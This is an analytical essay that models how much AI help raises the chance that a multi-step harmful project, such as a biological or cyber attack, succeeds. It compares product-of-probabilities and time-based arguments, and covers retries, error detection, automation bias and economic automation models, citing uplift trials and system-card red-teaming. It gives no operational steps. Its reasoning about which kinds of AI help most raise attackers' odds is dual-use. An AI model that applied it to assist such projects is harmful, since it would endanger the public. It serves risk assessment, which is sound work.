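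Downes and Hobbs criticize models of nuclear terrorism for treating all groups alike. They compare Aum Shinrikyo, a doomsday cult based largely in one rich country, with al-Qaeda, which operated across borders and sometimes in states without effective security forces. One set of step probabilities can hardly describe both. Kremer's theory also gives a reason to expect large differences between groups, because in his model, skilled workers end up in the same firms. As a result, multiplying the average step probabilities across all firms doesn't give their average probability of success, even if the product formula holds for each firm.

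*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the chance that an attacker with AI completes one type of cyberattack from beginning to end. Multiplying the probabilities for the separate phases gives 0.084, while evidence about whole attack chains gives 0.60, about seven times as much. The paper leaves the discrepancy as an open question and uses the higher figure. Dependence between phases would raise the whole-chain figure above a product of averages, as it does with the two groups. But the phase probabilities came from a different source and may have been too low, so the gap does not measure dependence.

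Dependence between steps can also lower the chance of success. Someone who spends most of a limited budget on one step has less left for the others, so succeeding at that step may make failure elsewhere more likely. AI could ease this problem by freeing time for the steps it doesn't help with. This effect is central to Gans and Goldfarb's model of automation, which Imas describes.

Skill differences also affect who is likely to cause a disaster. *Who Should We Fear More* models biological risk as a chain of steps. A few actors have great power and many have little, and more power means a better chance of success at each step. If an event occurred, the culprit would probably be a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. With fewer steps in the chain, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits.

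The earlier example shows why. Suppose there are 200 weak actors for every strong one, and each makes one attempt. With three steps, the strong actor has 0.73 expected successes and the 200 weak actors have 0.2 in total. Perfect AI help on a step has the same effect as removing that step. With two steps left, the strong actor's expected successes rise only to 0.81, while the weak actors' total rises to 2.

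## Retries, unnoticed errors and deadlines

Amdahl's law assumes that every step eventually succeeds, while the product formula allows one attempt at each step. Most real projects fall between these, because people who fail at a step often retry until they succeed or run out of time. The time argument and the failure argument are cases of one model, and they differ in what happens after a failure.

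### What a failure costs

Local retry means repeating only the step that failed, after noticing the failure. If each attempt takes time t and succeeds with probability p, a person needs 1/p attempts on average. For the whole project:

expected time = t₁/p₁ + t₂/p₂ + ... + tₙ/pₙ

With local retry and one week per attempt, the ten-step project takes 16.7 weeks on average without AI. Raising the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9 on five steps cuts this to 13.9 weeks, making the project 1.2 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the same figure because, under local retry, making a step more reliable only reduces the time it takes. AI makes half the work 1.5 times as fast, and 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1.5) is 1.2.

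Now suppose that failures show only at the end, and the person then has to repeat everything:

expected time = (t₁ + t₂ + ... + tₙ) / (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)

The project's expected time is now about 1,654 weeks without AI and 218 weeks with it. This 7.6-fold reduction equals the relative uplift for a single attempt, because the expected number of runs is one divided by the chance that a run succeeds. Nobody would keep trying for 32 years, so in practice the project fails without AI.

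*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) includes both formulas in an economic model of automation. A worker who hands a single step to an AI system spends t/q on it on average, where t is the time needed to prompt the system and check one result, and q is the system's chance of success. If the system does several steps in a row and the worker checks only the last result, the expected time is t divided by the product of all the q's.

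Checking only at the end can still take less effort. In one of the paper's examples, the AI succeeds at three consecutive steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, so about three in four runs fail. Running all three steps together still takes less than half as much effort as choosing the easiest method for each step separately, because after a failed run the worker only has to prompt and check again. Discovering a failure late wastes much more effort when every run takes weeks of physical work.

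An older parable covers the case where people notice a failure at once but lose all their progress. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. When the phone rings, Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only the one he is working on. With a 1% chance of interruption per part, Simon calculated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Teaching notes from MIT credit Nancy Lynch with spotting a flaw in this calculation, but a more careful one still gives about 2,000.

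The ten-step project can follow Hora's rule, Tempus's rule or the harsher one where failures stay hidden until the end:

| After a failure, the person... | Expected weeks without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| notices at once and repeats only that step | 16.7 | 13.9 | 1.2 |
| notices at once but starts again from step 1 | 411 | 57 to 119 | 3.5 to 7.2 |
| notices only at the end and starts again | 1,654 | 218 | 7.6 |

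The middle row has a range because the project's length depends on which five steps AI helps with. The project takes 57 weeks if AI helps with the last five and 119 weeks if it helps with the first five, because a late failure destroys more work than an early one.

### A limited number of attempts

People usually can't repeat a step for ever. If they can make k attempts, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then:

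chance of completing the step = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose AI raises the chance that a single attempt at a step succeeds from 30% to 60%. With one attempt, the chance of completing the step doubles. With three attempts, it rises from 66% to 94%, a factor of 1.4. With ten, it is already 97% without AI, so AI adds less than 3 percentage points.

In the ten-step project, the relative uplift falls from 7.6 with one attempt at each step to 2.3 with two, 1.4 with three and 1.05 with five. The absolute uplift rises from 4 percentage points with one attempt to 22 with two, then falls to 20 with three and 5 with five. A second attempt therefore reduces the relative uplift but greatly increases the number of extra successes AI causes.

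Repeating the whole project reduces the ratio much more slowly. With ten complete runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 5.9% without AI and 37.5% with it, still a ratio of 6.4.

The formula assumes that attempts at a step are independent, but an attempt is often more likely to fail if the previous one did. METR has AI agents attempt the same task several times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis in which the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of these sets of attempts, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Similarly, people who misunderstand a step will probably repeat the mistake until something corrects it.

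Retries reduce AI's contribution less when some people would fail every time without help. Suppose that half the people attempting a step succeed 60% of the time, and the other half never succeed because they have misunderstood something. The average success rate on a first attempt is 30%, as before, but ten attempts raise it only to 50% because the second group keeps failing. If AI clears up the misunderstanding, everyone has a 60% chance per attempt, and nearly everyone succeeds within ten. The relative uplift is 2 with either one attempt or ten. Plentiful retries are therefore a reason to expect little uplift only if people would eventually have succeeded without help.

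### How saved time becomes a higher chance of success

A deadline also limits the number of attempts, so a person who works faster can make more of them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), participants could attempt each laboratory task as often as they liked until the trial ended after eight weeks.

The table gives the chance of finishing the ten-step project by various deadlines, with local retry and one week per attempt. The third column shows the usual example. In the last column, AI makes the five assisted steps instant but no more reliable.

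| Deadline | No AI | More reliable steps | Instantaneous steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 0.6% | 4.6% | 83% |
| 12 weeks | 8.3% | 32% | 94% |
| 15 weeks | 40% | 77% | 99% |
| 20 weeks | 87% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A ten-week deadline leaves no time for even one failure without AI, so the product formula applies and more reliable steps give a relative uplift of 7.6. With a 20-week deadline, the same help gives an uplift of only 1.13, because most people would have finished anyway.

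In the last column, the project runs only twice as fast by Amdahl's law, but success within ten weeks becomes 138 times as likely. The five instantaneous steps take no time to repeat, so the person has all ten weeks for the other five. This is an extreme case, and it depends on the person noticing every failure immediately.

Saved time also helps when nobody has set a deadline but the project could end early, because the people involved give up or somebody stops them. If this risk is constant at λ per week, the chance that a project lasting T weeks survives to the end is:

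survival = exp(−λT)

When λT = 3, or a risk of about 6% a week for a year-long project, the chance of survival is 5%. Halving T raises it to 22%, a relative uplift of 4.5, even if the work doesn't improve. When λT = 0.1, halving T raises the chance of survival only from 90% to 95%.

If the assisted steps take a share f of the time, eliminating them multiplies the chance of survival by at most exp(λfT). This equals S₀^(−f), where S₀ is the chance of survival without AI. The ceiling in the failure argument has the same form, but uses the share of difficulty instead of the share of time. Amdahl's f therefore still matters, but the same f has a larger effect when survival without AI is less likely.

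Whether the risk of being noticed builds up with time is an empirical question. eurydicelives instead attaches that risk to each step. If that is right, doing the same steps faster doesn't reduce the risk, but needing fewer attempts does.

### Noticing and diagnosing errors

A person can retry just the failed step only if they notice the failure. In the ten-step project with failures hidden until the end, one reliable check after step 5 would cut the expected time from 1,654 weeks to 129. This saves more time than using AI to make five steps more reliable.

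The same holds for the chance of success. Let d be the chance that a person notices a failed attempt. They repeat the step when they notice a failure, and carry on with a spoiled result when they don't. If they can repeat it as often as necessary, then:

chance that the step ends in success = p / (1 − (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.6, the result is 0.6 if the person never notices a failure and 0.9 if they notice five failures out of six. An AI system that helped people notice five out of six failures, without making them better at carrying out any step, could therefore provide the same 7.6-fold uplift as in the example.

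Someone who notices a failure but can't tell what went wrong may repeat it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial with computer-based tasks, gives some evidence that AI helps with this. Access to AI models raised the share of novices' answers containing a major error correction by 37 percentage points, while the shares with independent explanation or research did not change significantly. The estimate is rough (the 95% interval runs from 6 to 67 points), and an AI model classified the answers. Only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help, so people may misjudge how AI improves their work.

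Participants also judged their own answers poorly. When they were completely confident, their average accuracy was about 45% with AI and 35% without it. AI made confidence a slightly better guide to accuracy, but someone who checked only the answers they doubted would still have missed many mistakes.

Knowing when to doubt the AI's advice may take expertise. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while users who did not know how carried the errors forward. The model's first plans were too optimistic and understated practical obstacles, but it readily revised them when users challenged it.

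This observation came from red-teaming rather than a randomised comparison, so the people who challenged the model may have been better in other ways. The testers also generally used a version without the usual safeguards, in which Anthropic thinks these faults may be more pronounced. Still, Hong and colleagues suggest that their novices may similarly have lacked the knowledge to recognise wrong answers or ask the right follow-up questions. If AI mostly helps people who can already check its answers, the average gain on a step will understate the gain for skilled groups, who account for a large share of whole-project successes.

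The gap between specialists and non-specialists may be narrow for planning. In a defensive exercise described in the system card, independent graders could not reliably distinguish plans by biologists who specialised in the subject from plans by biologists who didn't. But all five biologists had doctorates and worked with an AI expert, so the result is weak evidence about novices working alone.

An AI agent that carries out steps itself also has to notice its own errors. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's data roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for every minute a person would need for the task. Under that rule, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks. About half succeeded at 1.5 hours and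 more than 20% at 12 hours, where a constant risk would predict 6%.

Ord has since concluded that the agents' risk of failure probably declines during a task. According to Zhao, the curves can't show whether it does. They would look the same if the risk were constant within each task but some tasks were harder than others. The curves alone therefore can't show whether agents are able to recover.

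### Confident wrong advice

AI help can also make a step worse when people trust bad advice, which neither argument takes into account. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) looks back at a trial with 758 management consultants. On a task that was beyond GPT-4's ability, 84.5% of those working without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received a short introduction to prompting it. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might well solve that task, but the danger remains wherever a model's wrong answers look as convincing as its right ones.

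Longer training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They scored 84.9% when the AI's recommendations were sound, and 73.3% when the researchers had planted errors in its recommendations for half the cases. Every doctor had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

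Expertise helps more, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong, so the figures measure how people respond to bad advice, not how often a real system gives it.

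If wrong advice on a sixth step in the ten-step example cut that step's chance of success by a factor of four, about the drop among the inexperienced radiologists, the relative uplift for the whole project would fall from 7.6 to 1.9. With two such steps, the project would be less than half as likely to succeed as without AI. A few serious errors can therefore cancel many gains, but one bad step doesn't make AI useless unless it nearly always ruins the project.

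Retrying helps less when a step failed from wrong advice than when it failed from bad luck, because a person who keeps following the same advice keeps failing for the same reason. False reassurance harms the project even more, since it makes the person less likely to notice the failure.

### Which argument fits which project

The better guide depends on what people can do after a failure, and on how much time they have:

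| Conditions | Better guide | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People notice failures at once, can repeat a step as often as necessary and have plenty of time | Time argument | Better reliability only shortens the project |
| Each step allows one attempt, or failures show only at the end | Failure argument | Gains on separate steps multiply |
| People have many attempts but keep failing for the same reason | Failure argument | Retries don't replace the missing understanding |
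| Each step allows a few independent attempts | Neither alone | The relative uplift shrinks with every extra attempt, so one has to count them |
| The deadline is tight, but people can repeat failed steps | Neither alone | Saved time buys more attempts |
| The project faces a constant risk of ending early | Neither alone | Saved time raises the chance of reaching the end |
| The AI gives convincing wrong advice that the user can't check | Neither | Help can lower the chance of success |
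| A step without AI help is impossible for the group | Neither | The chance of success stays at zero |

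## Task-based automation models: how far weak steps limit the whole

Besides Amdahl's law and the product formula, there are other ways of combining steps, developed by economists who study automation. These economists ask how much a firm or a whole economy gains when machines take over part of its work, which is close to asking how much partial AI help helps a project. Some of their models predict small, slow gains, while others predict little change at first and then a sudden improvement.

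*Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) sets out the standard approach, the task model, which builds on work by Zeira in 1998 and later by Acemoglu and Restrepo. In this model, making a product means completing a set of tasks. To make a car, a firm has to design it, buy the parts, assemble them and weld them. Either workers or machines can do each task, and one can fully replace the other, as a welding robot replaces a welder. But one task may be a poor substitute for another, or no substitute at all, since extra welding doesn't make up for a missing design.

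### One formula for averaging the tasks

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose AI makes task 1 s₁ times as productive, task 2 s₂ times as productive and so on. The gain for the whole is:

S = (w₁s₁^ρ + w₂s₂^ρ + ... + wₙsₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weights w add up to one. In economic work, each weight is the task's share of total costs before the change. The result is a kind of average of the gains on all the tasks, and a lower σ pulls it towards the smallest gains.

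The table shows what happens when tasks with half the total weight become ten times as productive, and when they become infinitely productive.

| Elasticity (σ) | Tenfold gain on half the tasks | Infinite gain on half the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 0.61 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0 (the worst task sets the total) | 1 | 1 |

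With perfect substitutes, S is the ordinary average of 10 and 1. When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is one half, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with shares of cost in place of shares of time. When σ is below one, S always has a ceiling, which falls quickly as σ falls.

The formula keeps the effort on each task fixed, as on an assembly line where workers never leave their stations. A person who does the tasks one after another can move on to the slow ones sooner, so the gain is 1.8 even if σ is zero.

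The models in this family average the gains across tasks, whereas Kremer's model multiplies the steps' probabilities of success. An average can't exceed its largest input, so if no task gains more than 50%, the whole can't either, at any elasticity. In the ten-step project, AI makes success 1.5 times as likely on each of five steps, which under Kremer's model makes the whole project 7.6 times as likely to succeed. When σ is one, the averaging formula gives the geometric mean of the ten gains, about 1.225. Kremer's model multiplies the ten gains without averaging them, so the overall gain is 1.225 to the tenth power, or 7.6.

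Averaging gains makes sense for quantities. If every worker in a factory becomes twice as productive, the factory makes twice as many cars. But when a project needs every step to succeed, the steps' probabilities multiply, so making each of ten steps twice as likely to succeed makes the project 1,024 times as likely to succeed.

### The case for small gains

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) measures how much automation has contributed to American growth since 1950 and uses the results to simulate the effects of AI. In the simulation, growth speeds up for at least 75 years, because automation helps people find new ideas, which lead to more automation. But it speeds up slowly. In the January 2026 version, output is only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would have been with constant growth.

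The 4% and 19% measure only what the economy gains from going faster than before, not the whole benefit of AI. Constant growth already includes automation at roughly its historical pace, which contributes a great deal. In a March revision of their paper, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

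The acceleration is slow because Jones and Tonetti treat tasks as "weak links". They connect this term with Kremer, but use the averaging formula with a low σ instead of his product. Nobody can observe σ directly, so Jones and Tonetti start from estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates should be too high for σ, since a firm facing higher wages can also give machines tasks that people used to do.

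They find further support in business spending on computing. A computer chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other tasks, businesses should have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper.

This evidence supports a σ below one but doesn't determine its value. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in January and 0.3 in March, which helped lower their projected gain by 2060 from 19% to 13%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that models of AI-driven growth have used values from 0.5 to 0.67. For research, estimates of how well computing power replaces researchers range from not at all to easily.

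The choice of σ matters a lot when AI becomes very good at part of the work. Jones and Tonetti consider what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that account for a third of the economy. GDP would rise by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3 and by 50% with σ at 0.5, and it would more than triple with σ at 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti's measure of past automation is also rough. They asked ChatGPT to list the important tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In January, they called this step the key weak link in their results. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and workers improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the evidence that machines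 improve faster nearly disappears.

Even with σ at 0.3, the gains can become large. Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In that simulation, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. If people always had to do 5% of the tasks, infinite productivity on the other 95% would multiply output by only about 3.6, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

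Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the focus on σ is misplaced, because σ stops holding back growth once people no longer do the weak tasks. The blogger expects robots to do general-purpose work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and therefore forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case in Jones's later simulations. The date for robots is one person's guess, but the objection is sound. The slow-growth result requires both that weak tasks hold back the whole and that they stay weak for decades, and the historical data support the first assumption much better than the second.

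### The case for sudden gains

Jones and Tonetti model automation as spreading smoothly across a whole economy. Demirer and colleagues model a single workflow in which someone has to complete every step, and find that progress can be uneven. They call several AI steps in a row with one check at the end a chain. A chain saves effort, but the longer it is, the more often it fails. When AI is unreliable, it is best to use short chains or none. As AI improves, longer chains become worthwhile, and the best way to organise the work can change suddenly.

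They illustrate this with a workflow of two steps, one hard for AI and one easy. By hand, the hard step takes 6 units of time and the easy step 8. Prompting the AI and checking the result of the easy step, which comes last, takes 4 units per attempt, and the worker repeats failed attempts. The chance that AI succeeds at the hard step is its chance at the easy step raised to the eleventh power. These assumptions give the following expected times:

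| AI's chance on the easy step | On the hard step | Quickest arrangement | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | under 0.01% | Person does both | 14 |
| 80% | 9% | AI does the easy step | 11 |
| 92% | 40% | AI does the easy step | 10.3 |
| 96% | 64% | AI does both, with one check | 6.5 |
| 100% | 100% | AI does both, with one check | 4 |

AI begins to save time once its chance of succeeding at the easy step passes 50%. Raising that chance from 50% to 92% saves less than 4 units of time, while raising it from 92% to 100% saves more than 6. Extrapolating from the savings below 92% would therefore badly underestimate the savings above it.

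The two arrangements take equally long at the point of the switch to a chain, just above 92%, so the switch itself saves no time. But each further improvement in the AI then saves nearly 30 times as much time as before, because it now makes both steps more reliable.

The order of the steps matters too, even when the share that AI can do stays the same. In another of their examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the quickest plan doesn't use AI at all and takes 28 units of time. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI can do both in one chain, and the total falls to about 24.

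Demirer and colleagues propose a fragmentation index to measure this. They imagine a planner who can foresee which steps the AI would complete on its first attempt. The planner puts each unbroken run of successes into one chain, unless doing the run by hand is quicker, and handles every other step separately in the quicker way. The index is the expected cost of this plan. If every check takes one unit of time and no step takes less than that by hand, the expected number of chains is:

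(q₁ + q₂ + ... + qₙ) − (q₁q₂ + q₂q₃ + ... + qₙ₋₁qₙ)

Here q₁ is the AI's chance of success on step 1, q₂ its chance on step 2, and so on. Reordering the steps changes only the second bracket, which is largest when the reliable steps are next to each other.

Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of success on each of five steps in a ten-step project, and a 10% chance on each of the other five. The planner expects to need 4.2 chains, each with its own check, if the reliable and unreliable steps alternate, but only 1.6 if all the reliable steps come first. The index is only a rough guide to the real cost. Under the same assumptions about time, Demirer and colleagues prove that it lies between 0.25 and 1.25 times the cost of the best possible plan.

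They then looked for these patterns in real work by combining human ratings of what AI could do with Anthropic's data on what AI is doing. They took the order of the steps from a catalogue of business processes written by practitioners and, to cover more occupations, had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. People used AI on consecutive steps far more often than chance would produce. People were also more likely to use AI for a step when they used it for the neighbouring steps, even among similar steps in different workflows. When two workflows had the same share of steps that AI could do, people used AI less in the one where those steps were more scattered.

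These findings fit the model, and the comparison of similar steps in different workflows is the most convincing of them. But neighbouring steps may be alike in ways that the ratings miss, such as using the same software, which would also lead people to use AI on both. The data also record where people use AI, not how much time it saves them, so they are evidence that the arrangement of steps matters but do not show the predicted sudden gains.

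Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* gives a different reason to expect the later gains to be larger. Doing a task makes people better at related tasks. If AI can do only a few tasks in a closely linked group, workers may keep doing some of those themselves to stay good at the rest, so output hardly changes. Once AI can do the remaining tasks too, nobody needs that practice, and output rises by more than it did at first.

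For example, a programmer might spend half the day writing code and half debugging it. An AI system that writes all the code would save half the day if debugging took no longer than before. But debugging unfamiliar code takes longer, and, as Trammell points out in a comment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), someone who is half as productive at it saves no time. If AI then learns to debug too, it saves the whole day.

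### What carries over to a harmful project

The figures of 4% and 19% are almost no use for estimating how much AI would help with one harmful project, because they measure amounts of output, and an economy with a weak sector still produces plenty. A σ of 0.3 measured in the American economy therefore puts no limit on the relative uplift for a project that needs every step. If AI did half of the ten-step project perfectly, the averaging formula with that σ would give a 1.35-fold gain, far below the 12.9-fold rise in the chance of success.

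People planning a harmful project may still find a different way to reach the same result, one that relies more on what AI does well. That would weaken any ceiling calculated from a fixed list of steps. But nobody can estimate this flexibility from data on what firms pay for machines and workers.

The long delay in Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't apply to a single project either. Growth in their model accelerates slowly because it depends on progress across an enormous range of tasks, from kindergarten teaching to electrical work. A single project depends only on progress in its own steps, which AI may take over much earlier or much later than the average task in the economy.

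In the task model, a firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker, and the gain is the difference in cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" when this difference is small. But a secretive group often can't hire a specialist at any wage, so without AI it may have to do the step badly or give up. Even a so-so technology could help such a group a great deal, in which case market data would understate the uplift.

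A firm that repeats a workflow thousands of times can try different arrangements, and competitors will copy the best one, but people who attempt a project once have little chance to discover which steps they can safely hand to AI together. The sudden improvement in Demirer and colleagues' model happens only if someone reorganises the work, and a small group may not manage this even when the AI is good enough.

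Long chains are much less attractive to someone who has only one attempt. In the two-step example, the chain becomes the quickest arrangement at a success rate of only about 39%. An office worker can accept that rate because they can prompt the AI again. Someone with one attempt would face about a 61% chance of failure, so they would do better to check each step until the AI was far more reliable. The jump in usefulness would therefore come later, but small improvements could still matter greatly. If the AI's chance of success on the easy step rose from 90% to 99%, the chain's chance of succeeding on the first attempt would rise from 28% to 89%.

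Wherever handing work over and checking it takes effort, AI helps more if the steps it can do are next to each other, even when no wages or market are involved. But this applies to AI that carries out steps itself. When an AI system only gives advice and a person does the physical work in between, there is no run of consecutive AI steps to extend, so the older approach of comparing steps separately is more accurate.

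Trammell's mechanism transfers most easily because it depends on how a person learns. Novices who let AI do the early steps may understand less when they reach the steps they have to do themselves. Uplift measured on the early steps would then overstate how much AI helps them with the whole project. An AI system that explained its work well could have the opposite effect by teaching them things they would never have learned alone.

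Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its risks arrive sooner, because damaging one link can break a whole chain. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In slides for a talk with the same title, Jones mentions Anthropic's Mythos model in connection with this risk.

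This argument is about weak links in the target. An attacker may need to break only one part of a system, while defenders have to keep every part working. But the attacker also has to complete a series of steps, any of which can be a weak link. Jones's examples both start with hacking, where AI can carry out many of the attacker's steps itself. The argument is weaker for projects with many physical steps, because the attacker may have to complete a long chain of steps before breaking one link in the target.

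## Bottleneck shifting: where freed effort goes

In the ten-step project, the person has a 0.6 chance of success on each unassisted step, whether or not AI helps with the other steps. But someone who no longer does half the work has more time for the other half, and may do it better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend longer on diagnosis.

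### Gans and Goldfarb's model

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, added this effect, which they call focus, to Kremer's model, in which the qualities of all tasks multiply. Imas describes the set-up:

- A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks.
- The quality of a task done by hand is a times the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's productivity.
- Output is the product of the n qualities.
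- The firm can rent a machine to do any task at a fixed quality θ, and the worker then spends no time on that task.

The tasks are all alike, so the worker does best by spending h/n hours on each:

output before = (a × h/n)^n

If machines take over k tasks, the worker divides the same h hours among the other n − k:

output after = θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n−k)

Let r be the machine's quality on a task divided by the quality the worker used to achieve, so r = θ / (a × h/n). Dividing output after by output before gives:

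gain = r^k × (n/(n − k))^(n−k)

The first factor shows how much better or worse the machines do their tasks than the worker did. The second is the focus effect, which is greater than one whenever the worker still has some tasks left. Output therefore rises if:

r > ((n − k)/n)^((n−k)/k)

The right-hand side is less than one, so output can rise even if the machines do their tasks somewhat worse than the worker did. With ten tasks and five machines, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the machines match the worker's old quality, the worker spends twice as long on each of the other five tasks and does each twice as well, so output rises 32-fold (2⁵).

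| Tasks automated, out of ten | Gain if machines match the worker's old quality | Lowest machine quality that keeps output steady |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 39% of the worker's |
| 3 | 12 | 44% |
| 5 | 32 | 50% |
| 7 | 37 | 60% |
| 9 | 10 | 77% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |

The gain peaks at about 39 with six tasks automated, then falls because the worker has fewer tasks left to improve. The machines also have to be better when they do more of the work.

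In this model, the value of automating one task depends on which others the firm has automated. At unchanged quality, the first machine adds 1.6 times the original output, the second 3.4 times and the third 6.2 times. If renting each machine costs twice the original output, the firm loses money on one machine but profits from three. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles, even when the machines improve smoothly. Demirer and colleagues also predict sudden adoption, but in their model the order of the steps causes it.

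Studying tasks one at a time therefore gives the wrong total. Automating any one task alone raises output 2.6-fold. Adding five such gains predicts a 9-fold rise, and multiplying them predicts a 115-fold rise, but automating five tasks together raises output 32-fold.

### Why a real project gains less

The 32-fold gain requires quality to rise without limit. In a harmful project, the quality of a step is its chance of success, which can't exceed one. Doubling 0.6 would give 1.2, so extra time can at most make each of the five remaining steps certain to succeed. That limits the gain to (1/0.6)⁵, or about 12.9.

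Under the failure argument, perfect AI help with five steps had the same ceiling. Here AI does its five steps no better than the person did, and the whole gain comes from the other steps.

Extra time also has diminishing returns. Suppose quality grows with time to the power 0.2. Doubling the time then raises quality by only 15%, which takes each remaining step from 0.6 to 0.69 and makes the whole project twice as likely to succeed. There is also less room for poor work by the AI, which now has to do its steps at least 87% as well as the person did, instead of 50%.

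The table compares several assumptions about the effect of doubling the time spent on a step. In each row, AI does five of the ten steps exactly as well as the person used to.

| Effect of twice the time on a remaining step | Chance of success on that step | Gain for the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Quality doubles, with no upper limit | not a possible probability | 32 |
| Success becomes certain | 1 | 12.9 |
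| The person gets a second independent attempt | 0.84 | 5.4 |
| Quality rises by 15% | 0.69 | 2 |
| None | 0.6 | 1 |

The power of 0.2 is only an illustration, and no single power is likely to fit every step. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* describes a typical curve from psychology: people with very little time do no better than chance, then accuracy rises steeply with more time and levels off. The curve comes from split-second decisions, so it is only an analogy for work that takes weeks, but it suggests that freed time helps most when the person had been rushing.

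Freed time also helps more if the person can wait to see which steps need it. Suppose each attempt at a remaining step takes a week, the person notices failures at once, and they have ten weeks for the five steps. If they reserve two weeks for each step, they have a 42% chance of completing all five. If they move on as soon as a step succeeds and keep the spare weeks for steps that fail, the chance is 83%.

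Spending the freed time on the remaining steps adds to the gain from AI's help on its own steps. If AI raises the chance of success on each of its five steps from 0.6 to 0.9, as in the original example, and the freed time doubles the chance of completing all of the other five, the whole project's chance of success rises from 0.6% to 9.2%. The relative uplift is 15, compared with 7.6 without the freed time. A researcher who measured only the five assisted steps would miss half of that uplift.

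### How the bottleneck moves

When AI removes one bottleneck, another step becomes the bottleneck. *Constraint Migration* (Phetmanee, 2026) models cybersecurity work as a series of stages in which the slowest sets the pace. If three stages can handle 3, 1 and 4 cases a day, the series handles one a day. Making the second stage ten times as fast raises the total to three, because the first stage is now the slowest. Speeding up the first or third stage instead would not have raised the total.

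Phetmanee proves that the overall pace rises only if every stage tied for slowest gets faster. If people have to do certain stages at their old speed, the slowest of those limits the overall pace, however fast the machines become. Code review, the new bottleneck in software teams, also lets some of the AI's mistakes through, and according to *Queue & AI* (2026), these create extra work later.

In Phetmanee's model, each stage has its own capacity, so nobody moves from a fast stage to help at a slow one. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the worker can freely move time between tasks. A small group with a harmful project probably falls between the two, since the same few people do most of the work but can't all do every part of it.

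Improving any step raises a project's chance of success, but the size of the increase depends on the other steps. Suppose a project has two barriers, and a person has a 10% chance of getting past each. The chance of getting past both is 1%. Removing one barrier raises it to 10%, and removing the second raises it to 100%. Each removal makes success ten times as likely, but the first adds 9 percentage points and the second adds 90.

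Engineers have a standard measure for this, called Birnbaum's measure. *TPK4120*, a set of lecture notes on reliability (Vatn, 2021), defines it as the rate at which a system's reliability changes as one component's reliability changes. If the system needs every component, the measure for one component is the product of the reliabilities of all the others. For the second barrier, it is 0.1 while the first barrier stands and 1 once the first is gone. So if an AI system raises a person's chance of passing the second barrier by one percentage point, the project's chance of success rises by a tenth of a point while the first barrier stands and by a full point once it is gone.

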